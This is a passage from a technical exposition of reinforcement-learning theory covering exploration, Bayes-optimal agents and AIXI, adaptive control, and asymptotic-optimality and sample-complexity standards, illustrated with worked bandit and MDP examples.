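With a prior probability of 0.4, the agent tests B, and after that one pull all the entries in the first two rows are zero. With a prior probability of 0.05, it always pulls A, so the last row never changes. The agent with the 0.05 prior has no forecast error even at the start, but it loses half of the achievable value forever.

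The loss can't be negative, so once the forecast error has vanished, the underrating can't be negative either. An agent can overrate its prospects for a while, as in the first row, but acting on the overestimate reveals the error. The same asymmetry kept the greedy agent away from the better treatment, and here it affects an agent that plans for its own learning. It also suggests the remedy that optimistic agents build on, since the loss has to vanish if the agent's estimate of the best achievable value never falls below the truth.

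An agent can underrate an action without holding a strong false belief. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six positions on which the agent can move left or right. The left end, where it starts, gives a reward of 0 per step, the four middle positions give −1, and the right end gives either 1 or −1. (Rewards here may be negative, which only rescales the bounds.) Suppose the agent considers both cases equally likely, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the right end really gives 1. Walking there and staying is then worth $2\gamma^4 - 1 \approx 0.31$. In the bad case, the agent would walk there and back and receive −1 on nine steps, for a value of $-(1-\gamma^9) \approx -0.61$. The average is about −0.15, so the agent stays where it is. It correctly estimates the value of staying as 0, but it underrates walking to the right end, which is really worth 0.31.

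Conversely, the agent can be quite wrong about an action without any loss, because only the estimate of the best achievable value matters. If B gives a reward of 0.3 and the agent believes it gives 0.1, A is still the better lever.

The decomposition assumes perfect planning. An agent with a limited search has $V^\pi_\xi < V^*_\xi$, which adds a third term to the sum, $V^*_\xi - V^\pi_\xi$. This term is the value the agent loses through poor planning, according to its own beliefs. For the agent that looks five pulls ahead in a thousand-pull game, it was the 50 units of reward the agent gave up by never testing lever B.

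### Why predictors do not have this problem

An investor too small to move prices sees tomorrow's price even if she doesn't buy today, so she learns what the purchase would have earned.

In passive sequence prediction of this kind, the distance $D(h)$ is the same for every policy, because the policy doesn't affect what the agent observes. When the mixture merges with the truth, the value estimates of all policies converge together. The estimate of the best achievable value also converges, since its error is at most $D(h)$. Underrating therefore disappears as the forecast error does, so good prediction is enough for good decisions.

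Leike's bounds show that a predictor makes few extra errors from not knowing the true model. Suppose a forecaster announces "rain" or "dry" each day, and the true probability of rain, given the past, is always at least 90% or at most 10%. If her prior weight on the true model is one in a thousand, Leike's bound for such cases is $\ln(1000)/0.4 \approx 17$, so she can expect to make at most about 17 more wrong forecasts than someone who knows the true probabilities, however many days she continues. She may even forecast as well as possible with inaccurate beliefs. If it rains on a third of all days, independently of the past, and she thinks it rains on a quarter of them, she announces "dry" every day, as the best possible forecaster would.

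Sunehag and Hutter explain the difference using bets. If an agent sees a bet's outcome only when it accepts the bet, it has to accept bets to learn about the world, and what it learns early can raise its later earnings. They conclude that caution suits passive prediction, but an active agent has to take risks to generate the experience it learns from.

### The same result in control theory

Control engineers encountered this problem long before the theory of universal agents existed. An adaptive controller estimates a system's unknown parameters while controlling it. The obvious design, certainty equivalence, fits the parameters by maximum likelihood at each step and applies the control law that would be best if the fit were exact. This controller is a greedy agent that uses a fitted model instead of a mixture.

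In 1974 Mandl proved that the estimates converge to the truth, and the average reward to the optimum, if any two candidate parameters give different predictions in every state and under every action, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) recount in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. Any behaviour then produces data that distinguish the candidates. The condition is very restrictive. Even a bandit with two levers violates it, because two candidates that differ only about lever B give the same predictions about lever A.

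Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without the condition. They consider a finite set of parameters $\alpha$, each with a control law $\varphi_\alpha$, fixed in advance, that gives an action for every state. At each step the controller applies the law that belongs to its current maximum likelihood estimate. They showed that the estimate converges to some $\alpha^*$ for which

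$$P_{\alpha^*}\big(y \mid x, \varphi_{\alpha^*}(x)\big) = P_{\alpha_0}\big(y \mid x, \varphi_{\alpha^*}(x)\big) \quad \text{for all states } x, y,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the true parameter. The same control law appears on both sides. The fitted model is right about the system as the controller now runs it, and it may be wrong about the system under every other law. (A match in every state presupposes that the chain keeps visiting every state. The agent in the hall never returns to the room, so its model has to be right only about the hall.) Rewards do not appear in the theorem, so the mismatch does not depend on what the controller is trying to achieve. Control engineers call it the closed-loop identification problem.

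Kumar and Becker added rewards in 1982. Let $J(\alpha,\varphi)$ be the long-run average reward of law $\varphi$ under parameter $\alpha$, and $J^*(\alpha)$ the best that any law achieves. If $\varphi_{\alpha^*}$ is optimal for $\alpha^*$, then

$$J^*(\alpha^*) = J(\alpha^*, \varphi_{\alpha^*}) = J(\alpha_0, \varphi_{\alpha^*}) \le J^*(\alpha_0).$$

The first equality holds by optimality, and the second follows from Borkar and Varaiya's result. This is the decomposition with zero forecast error. The model the controller settles on may underestimate the best achievable reward but never overestimates it.

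Continuous systems have the same problem. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) studies a system whose next state is $Ax + Bu$ plus noise, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control input. The controller sets $u = Kx$, with a gain $K$ computed from its estimates of $A$ and $B$. Once the estimates settle, so does $K$, and new data can identify only the sum $A + BK$. In one dimension with $K = -0.5$, the pairs $A = 1, B = 1$ and $A = 1.5, B = 2$ both give 0.5, so more data under this gain cannot distinguish them.

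Current systems have a similar design. DreamerV3, for example, trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict the results of actions, and then trains its policy on trajectories that the network generates. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) compare this separation of model learning and policy learning to certainty equivalence and argue that such systems inherit the closed-loop identification problem. They point out that world-model agents do poorly when rewards are sparse, because the randomness that training encourages in the policy often doesn't produce enough exploration. The comparison is an analogy, since Borkar and Varaiya's theorem assumes a finite set of possible parameter values and an exact maximum likelihood fit, and a neural network provides neither.

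### What a builder can check

An agent's builder can measure the forecast error by comparing the agent's predicted values with the discounted rewards it then collects. If the two keep differing, either the agent needs more time or its class of environments does not contain the true one. Even if they agree, the underrating may still be large, and the builder can't compute it because it depends on the unknown $V^*_\mu$.

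What the builder can find out is whether a value estimate rests on data or on the prior. For a Bayesian agent, Bayes' rule gives an exact test. The posterior odds of two environments are

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu' \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\nu')} \cdot \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\nu'(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the agent rates action $b$ below action $a$. The builder picks from the class an environment $\nu'$ in which $b$ is better, compares it with the agent's favourite $\nu$, and looks at the last fraction. A value of a million means the history contains strong evidence against $\nu'$. If the value is 1, the history contains no such evidence, and the agent prefers $\nu$ only because $\nu$ had the higher prior weight. If $\nu$ and $\nu'$ differ only in what lever B does, and the agent has never pulled B, the fraction is still 1 after a million pulls of lever A.

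A cruder test is to change the prior and compute the estimates again. Suppose $a$ has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials and $b$ has failed in its only trial. With a uniform prior on each success rate, the estimates are 0.50 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$. Adding eight imaginary successes for each action to that prior changes the estimates to 0.50 and 0.82. This reverses the ranking, almost entirely by raising the estimate for $b$.

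The builder has to check the data behind every later action that a good plan might include, as well as counting the trials of the action itself. The agent in the hall underrated *go* only because of the unopened box one step further on.

When an agent estimates an action's value from data about another action, the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed link between the two, and the agent may never act in a way that tests that link. A table of counts has no links between actions, and the builder of a hand-made class of environments can list the links in it. A neural network generalises from the actions in its training data to all the others in ways nobody has written down, so the direct way to check its estimate for an untried action is to take that action.

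## Choosing a performance standard that can be met

Taking an untested action costs reward whenever the action turns out to be worse, so an agent that starts out ignorant cannot act optimally from its first step. A builder who wants a guarantee has to decide how much loss to allow while the agent learns. Most standards measure the loss by the gap that the previous section split into underrating and forecast error:

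$$g_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

Since the agent doesn't know $\mu$, a standard has to hold in every environment of a class $\mathcal{M}$.

### What each standard tolerates

| Standard | Requirement | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| strong asymptotic optimality | $g_t \to 0$ with probability one | err as often as it likes before some unspecified date |
| weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t \to 0$ with probability one | make serious errors for ever, on a vanishing share of steps |
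| asymptotic optimality in mean | $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[g_t] \to 0$ | make serious errors for ever, with vanishing probability |
| strong, with tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\limsup_t g_t \le \varepsilon$ with probability one | lose up to $\varepsilon$ for ever |
| sublinear regret | $R_m/m \to 0$ | lose an unlimited total, at a vanishing rate per step |
| sample complexity $\Lambda$ | with probability at least $1-\delta$, $g_t > \varepsilon$ on at most $\Lambda$ steps | make $\Lambda$ serious errors, at any time |

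Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined the strong and weak standards. Regret here is the general form of the quantity from the bandit problem. It adds up rewards without discounting and compares the agent with the best policy from the very first step:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

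Leike gives an example of an agent that meets the weak standard but fails the strong one. One lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses 20 units of reward in its first million steps, so its regret is tiny and it meets the weak standard. It fails the strong standard because the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each step where it pulls the bad lever, and there are infinitely many such steps.

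Now let the agent pull the bad lever at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, using an independent coin flip each time. It loses about 14 units in a million steps and also keeps making mistakes forever. Yet it meets the strong standard, because a value is an expectation over the agent's future coin flips, and as $t$ grows, a bad pull in the near future becomes so unlikely that the gap goes to zero. If one coin flip instead committed the agent to a hundred bad pulls in a row, the gap would be large during every such run, so the agent would meet the standard in mean but fail the strong one.

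The weak standard and the standard in mean both permit infinitely many serious errors, and Leike notes that neither implies the other. The agent that errs at powers of two meets only the weak standard, because it is deterministic and so its expected gap at those steps equals its actual gap. An agent can also meet only the standard in mean. Suppose time is divided into periods that run from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}$, and the agent pulls the bad lever throughout period $k$ with probability $1/k$, independently of the other periods. The probability that it is pulling the bad lever at a given step goes to zero over time. But the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so the agent has infinitely many bad periods, and at the end of each one, that period alone accounts for about half of all its steps so far.

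A tolerance lets the agent explore at a constant rate, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a guarantee of this kind for its agent AIQI. The highest acceptable rate depends on the horizon. Suppose that optimal behaviour earns 1 per step and a single wrong action forfeits all reward from that step on. If the agent takes a wrong action with probability $q$ at each step, it loses a fraction $q/(1-\gamma+\gamma q)$ of the optimal value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses about half the value when $q = 0.01$ and about 5% when $q = 0.0005$.

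### Environments that outguess the agent

Lattimore and Hutter asked which of these standards an agent can meet over the class of all deterministic computable environments. A computable agent can meet none of them. For any computable deterministic policy with two actions, there is an environment that runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for the other. This environment is computable because the policy is. The agent's value in it is always 0, although the best achievable value is always 1.

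Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a random number generator would help, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the construction suggests that they were right. If the environment can accurately compute the policy's action probabilities, it can give a reward of 1 for whichever action it calculates to be less likely. The agent's expected reward at every step is then at most slightly more than half of what is achievable.

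They also explain why a builder need not be discouraged by this result. The hostile environment is about as complex as the agent and is constructed only to defeat it. This is a realistic worry when the environment contains another learning agent, but much less of one otherwise. Smaller classes of environments avoid the problem. For example, a randomised agent can be both computable and weakly optimal in the class of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

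### Why a deterministic agent cannot keep testing

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in this class, even if computability is no obstacle.

1. Take an environment where the action *up* always pays 1/2 and *down* always pays 0. Call a run of *downs* long if it covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that takes 29 steps.
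2. At the start of a long run the agent's value is at most 3/8, so the gap is at least 1/8. A strongly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many long runs. Let $T$ be a date after the last of them.
3. Take a second environment that behaves the same, except that a long run of *downs* after $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every further *down*.
4. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same percepts in both environments and acts the same in both. It gets at most 1/2, while a policy that played *down* from now on would get about 3/4. The gap stays at about 1/4 for ever.

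The second environment is defined using only the number $T$ and the discount function, so it is computable even if the policy is not. The theorem therefore covers AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* interprets the theorem as ruling out every tolerance below 1/4 for deterministic policies. The proof as it stands rules out only tolerances below 1/8, because a policy could keep making long runs in the first environment, losing 1/8 in value each time.

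Leike stresses that the theorem says nothing about randomised policies. Step 2 is where they escape. A deterministic agent that is about to play 29 *downs* has already given up the reward, and its value shows it. A randomised agent can decide afresh at each step, and play *down* at step $t$ with a probability such as $1/\log t$. That probability goes to zero, so the gap goes to zero as well, even in the middle of a run. But $(1/\log t)^{29}$ shrinks so slowly that its sum over all $t$ is infinite, and with probability one the agent makes infinitely many long runs. No date $T$ exists after which it stops testing. (The universal agent Inq, which randomises its exploration in a more purposeful way, does meet the strong standard.)

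This escape is of little practical use. By step 22,000 the probability of a *down* has fallen to one in ten, and at that rate a run of 29 *downs* takes about $10^{29}$ steps to occur.

### An agent that is weakly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. It follows the optimal policy for the first environment in a fixed list that agrees with its whole history. At each step $t$, it also has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses actions by coin flips for $\log t$ steps.

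The agent moves down the list only when an environment makes a wrong prediction, and it can never move past the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment $\nu$. Suppose the optimal policy for $\nu$ were seriously suboptimal in the true environment on a share of steps that does not vanish. Then bursts would begin at infinitely many of those steps. During a burst, the coin flips match the truly optimal actions over the next $h$ steps with probability $2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the length of the effective horizon. This probability does not shrink over time, so a match would eventually occur. The percepts would then contradict $\nu$, and the agent would abandon it. Since the agent settled on $\nu$, the optimal policy for $\nu$ must be good enough on average.

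The agent spends only about 95 of its first million steps on bursts, and that share keeps falling. But by then a burst lasts only 14 steps, and bursts don't reach 29 steps until after about four trillion steps. The agent is also incomputable, because no algorithm can find the first computable environment that fits a history.

### How the discount function sets the price of a test

In both constructions, the agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, because a reward may lie at the end of a long sequence of unrewarded actions. It also has to do so infinitely often, which Leike illustrates with a class of environments where a path to a high reward opens at step $k$, with a different $k$ for each environment. An agent that finds the path closed at step 1,000 has learned nothing about whether it will open at step 1,001.

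Each test therefore takes about as long as the horizon, and whether the reward lost to testing becomes negligible on average depends on how fast the horizon grows relative to the agent's age. The table gives the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step $t$ | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99^t$ | 69 | 69 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | about 140 | about 1,390 |
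| $1/t^2$ | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

With the weights in the first two rows, a test takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life, whereas with those in the last row, an adequate test always takes about as long as the agent has lived so far.

Lattimore and Hutter turned this into a proof for the discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, which behave like $1/t^2$. Let *up* pay 1/2 and *down* pay 1/4, and suppose the agent tests *down* from step $t$ to step $2t$. By the end of the test, its value averaged over all steps so far is at least 1/64 below the optimum, however large $t$ is. A weakly optimal agent can therefore run only finitely many such tests. As before, there is then another environment in which a later test would have unlocked a reward of 1, and there the gap stays at 1/8 or more. So no deterministic agent, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under this discount function.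 Leike cites Lattimore's later generalisation that deterministic agents can be weakly optimal in all computable environments only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The standard in mean is less sensitive to this because it limits the probability that the agent is in the middle of a test, not the share of its life spent on tests. Thompson sampling meets this standard in any countable class of environments, whatever the discount function.

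### Counting errors in finite time

The limits so far set no time by which an agent must perform well, so it could behave badly for a trillion steps and still meet all of them. A sample-complexity bound sets a maximum number of serious errors in advance, although those errors may come late.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for any finite class of $N$ environments, without assumptions about states, recurrence or the absence of traps. Their algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of the environments that its experience has not yet ruled out. Among the policies that are optimal for some environment on the list, it finds the one whose predicted values differ most between two listed environments. If the difference exceeds a threshold, MERL follows that policy for one effective horizon and compares the reward with the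 two predictions. As long as the true environment is on the list, the policy's true value lies between the two predictions, so at least one is wrong by half the difference or more. A single discrepancy may be luck, so MERL adds up the discrepancies for each environment and removes the environment when the sum is too large to be due to chance. Once the remaining environments predict similar values for these policies, the optimal policy for any of them is close to optimal in the true one.

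Traditional algorithms for MDPs test their estimates of individual transition probabilities. MERL tests predicted rewards instead, because it cannot count transitions in a general environment, where no history occurs twice.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of steps on which the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)}$$

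up to logarithmic factors. (Lattimore and colleagues do not rescale values, so their formula has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator.) The constants are enormous. For ten environments and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof allows more than 65 million exploration phases before it even counts the logarithms. What the bound does show is how errors grow with the size of the class.

In general, no agent can improve on linear growth in the number of environments, except in the logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues show this with $N$ actions and $N$ environments, where action $k$ is slightly better than all others in environment $k$. Trying one action reveals nothing about the rest, so the agent has to test them one by one. A combination lock shows how bad linear growth can be. If the code has twenty binary digits and the lock gives no hint until all of them are right, there are about a million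 environments, and an agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Each further digit doubles both numbers.

Structure helps when one observation provides evidence about many environments. In a finite MDP, data about one transition eliminate every environment inconsistent with those data, and the number of errors grows at most quadratically with the number of states. Treating the same MDPs as an unstructured list would give a bound exponential in the number of states.

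For an infinite class, Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in a policy's value, over all policies and histories. If finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the class, a modified MERL has a similar error bound, with the number of balls in place of $N$ and a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$. The class of all computable environments has no such cover because it contains, for example, an environment for every date on which a path might open, and any two of these are far apart after some history. No agent has a finite error bound that holds for the whole class, so a builder who wants one must choose a smaller class.

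### What an agent can pass after ruining its prospects

The gap $g_t$ compares the agent with the best policy from its present history, which its own past actions shaped. If an agent enters a state where every action gives reward 0 forever, the best achievable value and the agent's own value are both 0 from then on. The gap is therefore also 0, and the agent performs perfectly by every standard in the table except regret. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this in 2011 and considered it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that an agent can damage permanently.

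Counting errors can even reward the leap. If learning a task takes a thousand seriously suboptimal steps and a trap is one step away, the agent that jumps into the trap has the lower count. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some contrived classes the algorithm with the best sample complexity would do exactly this. They regard it as a failure of the criterion, and MERL does not behave that way. (Later work showed that, under an assumption about the environment, the exploration needed for asymptotic optimality in all computable environments leads to ruin with probability one.)

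Regret does reflect the damage, because it compares the agent with a policy that never entered the trap. But no agent can keep its regret low in every environment. Leike gives an example with two environments. In each, one first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever, but the actions are swapped between the environments. Whichever action the agent takes, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two environments. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected regret is $m/2$ in both.

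The two kinds of standard are linked when the agent can repair its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy can expect almost the same value from then on as one that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference going to zero as $t$ grows. In a recoverable environment, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The converse is false, since the agent that pulls the bad lever at time steps that are powers of two has sublinear regret but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

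Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability hard to achieve. If recovering from a mistake takes 29 unrewarded steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses a quarter of the achievable value, however late it makes the mistake. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows over time, so the loss from the same 29 steps eventually becomes negligible, while the fraction of time spent on tests still tends to zero. With these weights, every finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other is recoverable.

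## Judging whether Bayesian planning explores enough

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects exploring to be worthwhile under its own plan, and it does not aim to be asymptotically optimal by any standard. Whether it meets such a standard anyway depends on the environment class, discount weights and prior its builder chooses.

### Where some policy succeeds, the Bayesian agent does too

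Hutter proved the main result in favour of Bayesian planning in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the best achievable value in every environment of the class. He showed that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising for a class whenever any policy is.

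The argument is easiest to follow for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps without discounting. Let $V$ stand for the total reward over that lifetime, and suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ loses at most $\Delta$ units of reward in every environment of the class, compared with the best policy for that environment. Then

$$w(\mu)\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \Delta.$$

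The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, and therefore the lowest weighted average loss. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ shows that the Bayesian agent loses at most $\Delta/w(\mu)$ in the true environment. If $\tilde\pi$ loses at most 1,000 units and the true environment has a prior weight of 1/100, the Bayesian agent loses at most 100,000 units. A loss that large would be all the reward available in a lifetime of 100,000 steps, but only 1% of the maximum over ten million steps.

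With discounting, the same inequalities hold at every step $t$, with posterior weights in place of prior ones and a policy $\tilde\pi_t$ that takes over at that step. The proof also requires the posterior weight of the true environment to stay bounded away from zero. This holds with probability one because the weight equals $w(\mu)/Y_t$, where $Y_t$ is the mixture's probability of the history divided by the true environment's, and $Y_t$ converges to a finite limit.

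Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about which histories the condition refers to. The policy $\tilde\pi_t$ has to do well from the history that the Bayesian agent has produced. Doing well on its own histories isn't enough, since the policy may have explored in ways the Bayesian agent never would. If a thorough explorer acted first while the Bayesian agent watched, the theorem would guarantee that the Bayesian agent had learned enough to act well.

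Hutter's main example avoids this difficulty. An MDP is ergodic, in his sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. For such processes, $\tilde\pi_t$ can ignore the whole history, take random actions for a while, estimate the transition table from the results, and then follow the optimal policy for that estimate. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter sets the random phase at about $m^{2/3}$ steps. This phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime, and the estimation error causes a loss of about the same size. For a million steps, that means 10,000 random steps and a loss of the order of 1%, up to constants that depend on the process. The Bayesian agent need not explore this clumsily, because the theorem requires only that $\tilde\pi_t$ exists.

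In the discounted case, the random phase must become a negligible part of the horizon. Hutter therefore requires $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ to tend to 1, so that the effective horizon grows without limit. The weights $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting, the usual choice, does not. The class of processes must also be countable, such as all ergodic MDPs with rational transition probabilities. The prior can be any that gives each process a positive weight. Bandits are a special case, and Hutter believed his result for a growing horizon was new even for them.

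### Abandoning the better treatment

Geometric discounting can make a Bayes-optimal agent explore too little, even in a bandit with a sensible prior. Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A cures 50% of patients. Treatment B cures either 90% or 10%, and the doctor assigns probability $p = 0.4$ to the 90% rate. The discount factor is 0.9 per patient.

A greedy doctor expects B to cure 42% and never tries it. The Bayes-optimal doctor does try it. Giving B to one patient, then staying with B after a cure and returning to A after a failure, is worth

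$$0.1 \cdot 0.42 + 0.9\,(0.42 \cdot 0.786 + 0.58 \cdot 0.5) = 0.60,$$

where 0.786 is the expected cure rate of B after one cure. If the first patient isn't cured, however, $p$ falls to 0.069, and a second trial would have to be worth more than 0.5. Assume, generously, that it would reveal B's true cure rate for certain. Its value would then be

$$(1-\gamma)(0.1 + 0.8p) + \gamma\,(0.5 + 0.4p),$$

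which exceeds 0.5 only if $p > (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is one eleventh (0.091), as with the two levers. A real trial reveals less and so cannot be worth more. The doctor goes back to A, and since patients on A provide no information about B, $p$ stays at 0.069 for ever.

One cure and one failure cancel out and return $p$ to 0.4, so the doctor continues with B until its failures first outnumber its cures. If B really cures 90% of patients, this eventually happens with probability $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. A doctor who plans perfectly then settles on the worse treatment and loses 0.4 expected cures per patient from then on. Economists call this incomplete learning, and Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 for a shop that experiments with its prices.

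Giving future patients more weight makes this problem rarer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, so one early failure need not make the doctor abandon B permanently. But for any fixed $\gamma$, a long enough run of failures pushes $p$ below the threshold, and neither number changes afterwards. With the weights $1/t^2$, the next patient has only about $1/t$ of the remaining weight, so the threshold falls towards zero as $t$ grows, while $p$ stays fixed. Hutter's theorem then guarantees that the doctor eventually returns to B if B is better.

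### AIXI settles for good enough

AIXI's class contains all computable environments, including many with permanent traps and many that change at some late date. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the class admits no self-optimising policies, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Hutter nevertheless wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in papers of 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Leike gives a short proof:

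1. Take a deterministic environment $\mu$ with two actions. *Safe* pays 1/2. *Test*, if the agent takes it at step $t$, starts a run of steps without any reward, which lasts until only a share $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left. Then the agent is back where it started.
2. Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent tests infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it starts a test, its true value is at most $1/t$. By on-policy value convergence, its own estimate of its value must approach zero at those moments too.
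3. This is impossible. Since $\mu$ predicts every percept correctly, its posterior weight never falls below $w(\mu)$. The agent could always play *safe* and get 1/2 in $\mu$, so its estimate is never below $w(\mu)/2$. It therefore tests only finitely often.
4. Let $T$ be a date after its last test. Take a second environment that copies $\mu$ up to $T$ and from then on pays 1 for every *test*. The agent sees the same percepts as in $\mu$ and acts the same, so it gets 1/2 for ever when it could get 1.

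The gap is 1/2 at every step after $T$, so the agent fails the weak standard and the standard in mean as well as the strong one. Under geometric discounting, other agents can meet the weak standard, so the general limits on deterministic agents do not by themselves explain AIXI's failure. The proof works for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight. A different prior changes only $T, and therefore the environment in which the agent fails. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, in which the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and further exploration not worthwhile.

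*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that shows when the judgement changes. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown date $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each date $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. The discount factor is 0.9.

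At step 0, the probability that action 1 already pays is 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it pays nothing, is worth

$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875.$$

Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at some point. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every date up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay drops to 1/103. A further test at any later step is worth at most

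$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \cdot 1 \approx 0.455,$$

even on the assumption that the agent gets the maximum reward whenever the date exists. The agent will therefore never test again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will go on collecting half of what it could have.

The agent stops exploring early. After a failed test at step $k$, the probability that the date ever comes is $1/(k+3)$, and another test can only be worthwhile if this exceeds $1/11$. A single failed test at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration for good. However the agent spaces its tests, no more than nine can fail in its lifetime. The prior gives even odds that action 1 will some day be the better choice, so it isn't biased against exploration. But it puts most of that probability on early dates, and after they have passed, the agent has little reason to expect a late one.

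### A prior that punishes every experiment

Leike and Hutter constructed priors under which AIXI may never explore at all. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define a feared environment $\rho$ that gives percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\rho$ gives a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior then combines the two:

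$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

(The weights in a universal prior may add up to less than one, and only their ratio matters here.) Every computable environment still has positive weight in $\xi'$, because it has positive weight in $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts give the same probability to every history $h$, so $\rho(h) = \xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of the feared environment is

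$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this weight is 0.952. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing in the feared environment and at most 1 in the rest of the mixture, which has weight 0.048, so the agent values departing at 0.048 or less. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. So whenever the agent expects a value above 0.05 from $\pi$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes.

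As long as the agent follows $\pi$, no evidence corrects the prior, because the likelihood ratio between $\rho$ and $\xi$ stays exactly 1. A single deviation followed by a positive reward would refute $\rho$, but the agent expects deviating to end all future reward. It therefore deviates only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following $\pi$ either.

Leike and Hutter apply this to very easy problems. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while guessing by coin toss would get about half. In a bandit, AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a positive average payoff, and in an MDP it can get stuck in any loop that yields some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure in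 the prediction task, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

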